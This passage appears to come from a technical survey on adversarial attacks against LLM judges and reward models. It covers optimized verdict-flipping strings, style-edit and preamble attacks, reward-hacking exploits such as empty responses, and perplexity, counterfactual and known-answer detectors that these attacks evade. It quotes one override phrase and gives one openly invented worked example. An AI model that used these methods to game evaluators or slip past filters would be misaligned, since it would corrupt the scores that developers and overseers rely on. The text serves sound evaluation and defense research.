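If each string flips a share p of cases, independently of the others, the share that at least one of K strings flips is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.3 and K = 10, this is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

This effect helps explain why the pools in *AdvJudge-Zero* usually flipped more than 90% of wrong responses, although the median string flipped only 30.3%. However, the strings were far from independent. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, ten independent strings as strong as the top-ranked one would have flipped 98%, but the actual top ten flipped 61.5%.

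The gap arises because some questions are easier to attack than others. Suppose every string works on 60% of the easy half of the questions and on none of the hard half. Each string then works on 30% of all the questions, but trying more of them can never raise the combined total above 50%.

A high pool rate can also come from a few strong strings. A quarter of the strings that Li and colleagues tested each flipped at least 63.2% of cases on its own. On Qwen3-30B, one ordinary word followed by a comma flipped 50% to 87% of wrong responses, depending on the dataset. A tester should therefore report the pool's size and the rates for one string, ten strings and the whole pool.

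The comparison without an attack needs as many attempts per request as the attack gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak added. No request succeeded when they generated one response to each. When they generated 100, at least one response succeeded for 50% of the requests according to a model-based evaluator, and for 100% according to a rule that only looked for refusal phrases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that, in a similar test, repeating each request 50 times without a jailbreak succeeded on 83% of requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak.

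For a pool of 936 strings, the matching control is 936 random strings of the same lengths. Li and colleagues did not report one.

### Replacing the answer or adding to it

Li and colleagues tested the AdvJudge-Zero strings both as the whole response and after a wrong answer. They made each wrong answer by putting the reference answer to a different question in a short concluding sentence, then appended one string. Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these wrong answers. The table shows how often at least one string in the pool worked, averaged over four datasets.

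| Judge | String replaces the response | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Master-RM | 5.8% | 0.0% |

The two tests rank the judges differently. Qwen3-4B did worse than Llama-3.2-3B when the string appeared alone, but much better when the string followed a wrong answer.

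Part of the drop may come from the second test using fewer strings. For most of the general-purpose judges, it used between 344 and 531, whereas the search on Llama-3.2-3B had found more than 5,000 on MATH alone. On the multi-subject dataset, Omni-Judge's rate was higher with appended strings (70.0%) than with replacement (49.5%), which suggests the choice of strings and questions matters too.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Gemma-3-4B's rate was 2% on each of the three math datasets and 26% on the multi-subject one. The wrong answers were single sentences, so the results may not hold for a full page of flawed work.

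### When a flip is the correct verdict

A search that rewards any Yes from the judge will also keep strings that contain a correct answer, where Yes is the right verdict. In the search that Li and colleagues ran on Omni-Judge itself, 491 of the 526 strings contained a correct answer. A tester who didn't check for correct answers would have reported 526 working strings instead of 35.

The researchers discarded a string if it contained the answer to any of the 50 search questions. That rule is too broad for short answers, since a string discarded for containing the digit 2 may still be a real attack on a question whose answer is 7. In the test with appended strings, they used a better rule and skipped a string only on questions whose answer it contained.

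Text matching can also miss correct answers written in another form. In a later attack on a hardened version of Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR, 18 of 685 candidate strings changed the verdict, and the researchers read all 18. Fifteen forged a second reference answer, which is a real attack of another kind. One was the correct polynomial with different spacing, so the judge was right to accept it. Another gave the right multiple-choice letter in lower case, which many teachers would accept. The remaining one was plainly a wrong answer with no forgery.

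Open-ended responses have no reference answer, so people have to read them. Gao had two annotators independently read 80 responses on which an attack had changed the verdict. They agreed on 75, and after a review of the other five, all 80 still counted as harmful. In two of the disputed cases, the added refusal sentence had misled the annotator as well. Testers can avoid this by having some readers grade the response without the added string.

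### New texts, both orders and random strings

A search picks lucky candidates as well as good ones. Suppose that adding a word shifts each text's grade at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average shift over 40 texts then has a standard error of about 0.08. If the search tried 20,000 such words, the luckiest would seem to add about 0.3 points, or four standard errors, but this gain would disappear on new texts.

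This is why Raina and colleagues tested their phrases on passages they had not used in the search. A tester who also chooses between several finished strings or lengths needs a third set of texts for that choice, separate from the search texts and the final test texts.

For pairwise judges, the tester should test both orders of the two responses, as in the JudgeDeceiver experiments. The strictest count includes only cases where the attacked response lost in both orders before the attack and won in both afterward.

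Random strings show how much of the effect comes from making the response longer or stranger. They should match the optimized string in position and token count. Random text did far worse than optimized text in tests by Maloyan and colleagues and in TOMPA. If random strings work as well as optimized ones, the judge still has a weakness, but an attacker can exploit it without a search.

### A worked test report

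The judge and all the numbers in this example are invented. The judge receives a science question with one right and one wrong answer and picks the better one. The tester can read the judge's log-probabilities and appends strings of 12 tokens to the wrong answer.

The tester runs 20 random searches of 500 steps each on 60 questions, in both orders, which takes 1.2 million judge calls. Each search yields one string. The tester picks the string that does best on another 50 questions and then runs the final test on 400 new ones.

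Without a string, the judge picks the right answer in both orders on 340 of the 400 questions (85%), and the tester attacks only those. The chosen string makes the wrong answer win in both orders on 89 of them. The string contains the word "copper", which is the right answer to four of the 89 questions, so the tester removes those four. Two people read the remaining 85 responses and confirm that the original answers are wrong. The other rows of the table also exclude cases where a string supplied the right answer.

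| What the tester adds to the wrong answer | Wrong answer wins in both orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen string | 85 of 340 | 25% |
| Chosen string, tokens shuffled | 7 of 340 | 2% |
| One random string | 3 of 340 | 1% |
| Any of the 20 optimized strings | 187 of 340 | 55% |
| Any of 20 random strings | 34 of 340 | 10% |
| Chosen string, replacing the wrong answer | 136 of 340 | 40% |
| Chosen string, on the search questions | 26 of 52 | 50% |

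The main finding could read: "With log-probability access and 1.2 million calls, we found a 12-token string that made the judge prefer a wrong answer in both orders on 25% of the questions it had previously judged correctly (95% confidence interval: 20% to 30%). A random string of the same length did so on 1%."

A less careful tester could have reported a much higher rate from the same experiment. Measuring only the search questions would have given 50%. On another 68 questions, the wrong answer won in only one order, and counting those as successes would have given 45%.

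The pool's 55% is a valid result if the report gives the pool's size, 20 strings, and compares the 55% with the 10% for 20 random strings. The 25% better describes the risk from someone who can submit only one answer. The 55% and the 40% matter more to a developer who plans to train a model on this judge's preferences.

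## Testing whether a sequence can be detected

A detector checks a response for signs of an attack before anyone relies on the judge's score. Raina and colleagues prefer detection to defenses that paraphrase the response or alter its characters, because such changes also affect the fluency and style that the judge is supposed to grade. A detector can still miss an attack or flag a response that contains none. Testers should report both error rates, since either one can be brought to zero by flagging everything or flagging nothing.

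### Perplexity over a whole text

The simplest detector computes the perplexity of the whole response with an ordinary language model and flags the response if the perplexity is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more responses that contain no attack.

Raina and colleagues tried this on the phrases they had found by greedy search. They made a second copy of every test summary and dialogue response, added a phrase to the end of the copy, and measured perplexity with the base version of Mistral-7B. Half of the texts in each test therefore contained an attack. The F1 score combines the filter's precision and recall in finding those texts:

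F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives results at the threshold with the best F1. Because half the texts in the set are attacked, the share of honest texts flagged, shown in the last column, equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

| Phrase | Precision | Recall | F1 | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, consistency, 2 words | 63.5% | 79.4% | 0.71 | 46% |
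| SummEval, consistency, 4 words | 67.9% | 81.9% | 0.74 | 39% |
| SummEval, overall, 2 words | 53.9% | 98.8% | 0.70 | 85% |
| SummEval, overall, 4 words | 64.7% | 81.3% | 0.72 | 44% |
| TopicalChat, continuity, 2 words | 66.2% | 84.4% | 0.74 | 43% |
| TopicalChat, continuity, 4 words | 74.8% | 79.5% | 0.77 | 27% |
| TopicalChat, overall, 2 words | 75.2% | 78.8% | 0.77 | 26% |
| TopicalChat, overall, 4 words | 78.5% | 85.1% | 0.82 | 23% |

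For the two-word continuity phrase, the paper reports an F1 of 81.7%, but the F1 calculated from the precision and recall beside it is 74.2%. The last row also has 81.7%, so the reported figure is probably a copying error. With the corrected value, the filter had a higher F1 on the four-word phrase than on the two-word phrase in all four pairs.

Raina and colleagues call perplexity fairly effective at separating attacked from unattacked text, but its F1 scores look less impressive next to those of a detector that flags everything. When half the texts are attacked, such a detector has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67. The perplexity filter came close to flagging everything when tested on the two-word phrase for overall quality on SummEval. Even in its best case, it rejected almost a quarter of the unattacked responses.

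These thresholds would work badly where attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses end in the four-word phrase from the last row. The filter would catch 85 of them but also flag about 2,300 honest responses, so only one flagged response in 28 would be an attack. A higher threshold would flag fewer honest responses but miss more attacks.

### Perplexity over a sliding window

A short string hardly changes the perplexity of a long text. A windowed filter therefore computes the perplexity of every run of, say, 10 tokens and flags the response if any run is above the threshold.

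Suppose an answer has 497 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 throughout, and an attacker adds three tokens with a perplexity of a million. Perplexity averages logarithms, so for a 10-token window that contains all three, the calculation is

e^((3 × ln 1,000,000 + 7 × ln 20) / 10) = 514

| What the filter measures | Without the string | With the string |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 20 | 21 |
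| The worst 32-token window | 20 | 55 |
| The worst 10-token window | 20 | 514 |

Real text is less even than this. A person's name, a chemical formula or a line of code can also give a short window a high perplexity. An answer of 500 tokens has 491 windows of 10 tokens, and one unusual window is enough to flag it, so the threshold must be higher for a windowed filter than for a whole-text filter.

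*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of a 10-token window on the TopicalChat phrase for overall quality. The researchers added the phrase to answers that Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, had given to MT-Bench questions. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 5% of the model's unaltered answers. The filter missed 4% of the answers with the phrase.

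In the test by Raina and colleagues, the whole-text filter missed 15% of responses with the four-word version of this phrase and flagged 23% of the honest ones. The window probably explains much of the improvement, although the two tests used different texts. The true rate may be slightly higher than 5%, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same honest answers they used to measure it.

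The phrase was easy to catch, but it raised the average score from the judge, Command R+, only from 7.29 to 7.41 out of 10. A tester should report how many responses both fooled the judge and passed the filter, because catching a string that doesn't fool the judge prevents no harm.

### Attacks that passed the filters

Zheng and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on their null model's answer, using the small model GPT-2 and a 32-token window. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among GPT-4's answers, so the filter would not reject any of them, but a single unusual answer could set the threshold too high. The null model's handwritten answer was below the threshold and passed the filter.

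That answer contains no tokens found by search, so its success shows that perplexity filters can miss handwritten forgeries but is not evidence about optimized sequences. Leaderboard operators could catch this null model more easily by checking for repeated answers, since it gives the same one to all 805 questions. They might also expose a universal phrase by looking for long passages that recur across a model's answers, unless the attacker rotated between several phrases.

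Shi and colleagues tested detectors more directly against optimized sequences in the final version of their JudgeDeceiver paper. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the whole-text perplexity filter, windowed perplexity filter and known-answer detection missed 40% to 100% of the attacks.

Known-answer detection gives a language model a task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret word, and places the suspicious text after it. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably overridden the instruction. This method is suited to injected commands like "ignore the instructions above". JudgeDeceiver's sequences only have to change which response a model chooses inside a judging prompt, so they may not stop it from repeating a word. The search that produces the sequences also penalizes high perplexity, which helps them pass the other two filters.

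A detector that misses 40% of attacks might still deter a company that would be publicly disqualified from a leaderboard if caught. It would do little against someone who plants doctored text in training data, because that attacker can try many times and loses nothing when a filter removes some of the attempts.

### Short strings with ordinary perplexity

The strings from AdvJudge-Zero are harder for a perplexity filter because they come from a model's own likely continuations. The lowest perplexity that Li and colleagues found on each question was at most 100 for these strings and for the ten master keys, but at least a million for strings found with gradients. A threshold of 1,000 would therefore flag every one of the gradient-found strings, but on every question at least one AdvJudge-Zero string would pass. (The string that passes is not necessarily one that fools the judge on that question.)

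These figures depend on the text before the string. Li and colleagues measured each string as the continuation of a heading that introduces a solution. The same string could be much less probable after a completed wrong answer, so a filter might work better when an attacker appends the string to one. No one has published a test of this. An empty response, the most common exploit in their training runs, contains no tokens and so has no perplexity, which means that catching it requires a separate length check.

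### Filtering out suspicious strings

A developer can also look for particular strings instead of improbable ones. In the transfer tests by Li and colleagues, strict filtering by content cut the false positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B, which also accepted ordinary words. On Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR, the rate was low with or without the filter (1.2% and 1.5%). Filtering leaves fewer strings that could fool a judge, which explains part of any drop but not the large difference between Omni-Judge and Qwen3-30B.

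The strict filter would be unusable on real responses, since honest solutions often contain words like "answer", "yes" and "no". Li and colleagues describe it as a way to find out which strings cause the errors. They also tested a milder version that a developer could use, which strips special markers from the response and standardizes its spacing. The published test covers only Qwen3-30B, where the rate went from 96% to 97%, a difference they attribute to chance. It does not include Omni-Judge, the judge most likely to benefit.

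Stripping markers is still worthwhile, because an honest answer rarely needs them. But when ordinary words fool the judge, the developer has to change the judge itself, for example by fine-tuning it on those strings.

### Grading against a false reference

Counterfactual evaluation tests whether the verdict depends on the reference answer and ignores what the response looks like. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* for what they call blind attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know the right answer and tries to make the judge give the same verdict whatever the reference is.

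The method works as follows:

1. Grade the response against the true reference. If the judge rejects it, the response is wrong and the process ends.
2. Replace the reference with an unrelated false answer, such as "penguin" for a question about a city.
3. Grade the same response again. If the judge now rejects it, accept the response as correct. If the judge accepts it again, flag it as an attack.

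A correct answer should pass the first grading and fail the second. Only responses that pass the first need to be graded again, so the number of judge calls at most doubles.

Liu and colleagues tested seven judges on 600 questions from six datasets. For each question, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack, which was the question slightly reworded. The table shows how many of the 600 attacks and 600 correct answers each judge accepted.

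| Judge | Attacks accepted, one grading | Attacks accepted, both gradings | Correct answers accepted, one grading | Correct answers accepted, both gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 | 591 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 1 | 586 | 571 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 587 | 568 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 481 | 15 | 585 | 555 |
| GPT-3.5 | 371 | 127 | 541 | 524 |
| Mistral-7B | 466 | 265 | 534 | 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 523 | 33 | 536 | 121 |

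The method worked almost perfectly on the three strongest judges. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rejected most of the attacks but also most of the correct answers. That judge was already unreliable, since it had accepted 502 of the 600 wrong answers in the first grading.

The wording of the prompts makes these results hard to generalize. The first prompt instructs the judge to output 1 if the input "aligns with the question", which a reworded question clearly does. That may be why the stronger models, which follow instructions more closely, accepted more of the attacks. The second prompt explicitly requires a 1 for a paraphrase of the question. Liu and colleagues thus showed that a judge can recognize one known attack when its prompt describes that attack. A fair test on optimized strings would keep the judge's normal prompt and change only the reference.

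Nobody has published such a test, but a simple calculation suggests what to expect. Suppose a string gets a Yes with probability p, whatever the reference, and the tester grades each accepted response against k false references and flags it if any of them also gets a Yes. The string gets through with probability

p × (1 − p)^k

AdvJudge-Zero's median string had a false positive rate of 30.3%. Such a string would fool the judge and escape detection 21% of the time with one false reference, and 10% with three. The real figures could be lower, because some questions are easier to attack than others, so a string that works once on a question is more likely to work on it again. Liu and colleagues also suggest using several false references, but to avoid flagging honest responses by mistake. One false reference might happen to resemble the true answer, so they would take a consensus.

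The more serious risk is that an attack could pass with the correct reference and fail with the wrong one, as a correct answer does. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large verifiers compare the reference with their own solution. If so, they would output Yes for an empty response when the reference was right and No when it was "penguin", and counterfactual evaluation would count the empty response as correct. A plausible but wrong reference would not help, since it would still contradict the verifier's own solution. A tester should therefore try the master keys and an empty response before relying on this method.

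Counterfactual evaluation suits binary verifiers that use a reference answer, and it could also work for learned metrics that compare a text with a reference. BLEURT scored the hotel passage highly against the reference "123", and scoring it again with a different reference would have exposed it. Pairwise judges, reward models and most absolute-scoring judges have no reference to replace. A developer might instead replace the question and check whether the response still scores well, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

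### Optimized attacks in readable text

An attacker can also optimize a sequence while keeping it readable, which leaves no odd string to find. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) present a method for doing this in *Adversarial Decoding* and report that automatic checks of fluency and readability could not distinguish its output from natural documents. They also note that earlier methods often produced detectable gibberish even when optimizing for low perplexity, so a readability filter might catch sequences that a perplexity filter misses.

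They used the method to plant documents that a search-assisted chatbot would retrieve and be influenced by, to jailbreak models, and to evade defensive filters, but they did not target judges. It is not yet known whether the same method can raise a judge's score as much as token sequences do.

Two other attacks did target judges. In BITE, the attack in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, a helper model applies one of eight style edits to an answer, such as making it longer or changing its tone, and the judge scores the result. A bandit algorithm uses the score to choose the next edit, balancing edits that have worked before against edits it has rarely tried. The attack stops after 25 rounds and needs far fewer queries than most token searches.

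On chatbot benchmarks, BITE raised scores by an average of 1.35 to 2.01 points on a 9-point scale, depending on the judge. The five judges included o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to a language model that compared the texts, most edited answers kept over 90% of the original meaning.

The researchers also tried style control, a defense that estimates how much features such as length and headers contribute to a score, then subtracts that amount. The edited answers' scores barely changed. This is surprising because the study also found that all five judges favored longer text. The researchers conclude that BITE exploits subtler preferences than those this defense measures.

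Some of BITE's gain may come from keeping the best of many scores. If a judge's score for the same text varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 25 gradings would average about one point above the mean. A fairer baseline is a version of the attack that also ran for 25 rounds but only rewrote the answer for clarity. The researchers compared the two on AI-written research papers, with these average review scores:

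| Judge | Original | Rewriting only | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.50 |

BITE beat plain rewriting by about 0.8 points on the first two judges and by 0.2 or less on the others. Clearer writing may also deserve a somewhat higher score. To find out how much of the gain is an error, people would have to grade the papers before and after the edits, without knowing which version they were reading.

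*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* trains a small model to write a preamble, a set of instructions that the answering model receives before each question. The training reward is the judge's score for the resulting answer. The judge sees only that answer, which the attack doesn't edit.

| Answering model | Judge | No attack | With trained preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
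| Command R7B | Command R+ | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| Command R | Command R+ | 7.83 | 8.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Command R+ | 8.06 | 8.22 |
| Command R7B | GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 |

The last row is a transfer test, since the training never used GPT-3.5. The gain for Llama-3.1-70B is small, about twice the variation between repeated runs.

The 10-token filter that had caught nearly all the universal phrases missed 90% of these answers. Its threshold flags up to 5% of honest text, so a 10% detection rate is little better than chance. Seven annotators who knew about the possible attacks did no better, labeling 20% of these answers as attacked, compared with 16% of the honest ones and 92% of those with the universal phrase. The sample seems to have had only 25 answers of each kind, so the gap between 20% and 16% would be a single answer.

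The preambles for the Llama model often repeated the same phrases, and when the researchers trained the preamble model without any written instruction, it produced strings of meaningless characters. The answers produced with these preambles still scored well. An optimized sequence can therefore influence a judge without appearing in the text the judge grades, so a filter on the response will not find it.

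Command R7B's scores on mathematics and reasoning questions rose noticeably with the preambles, but the share it answered correctly stayed at 25%, so the higher scores were undeserved. The researchers suggest that the judge was rewarding a neater layout, with the reasoning under clear headings. Comparing scores with the share of correct final answers would expose this kind of inflation, but only on questions with known answers.
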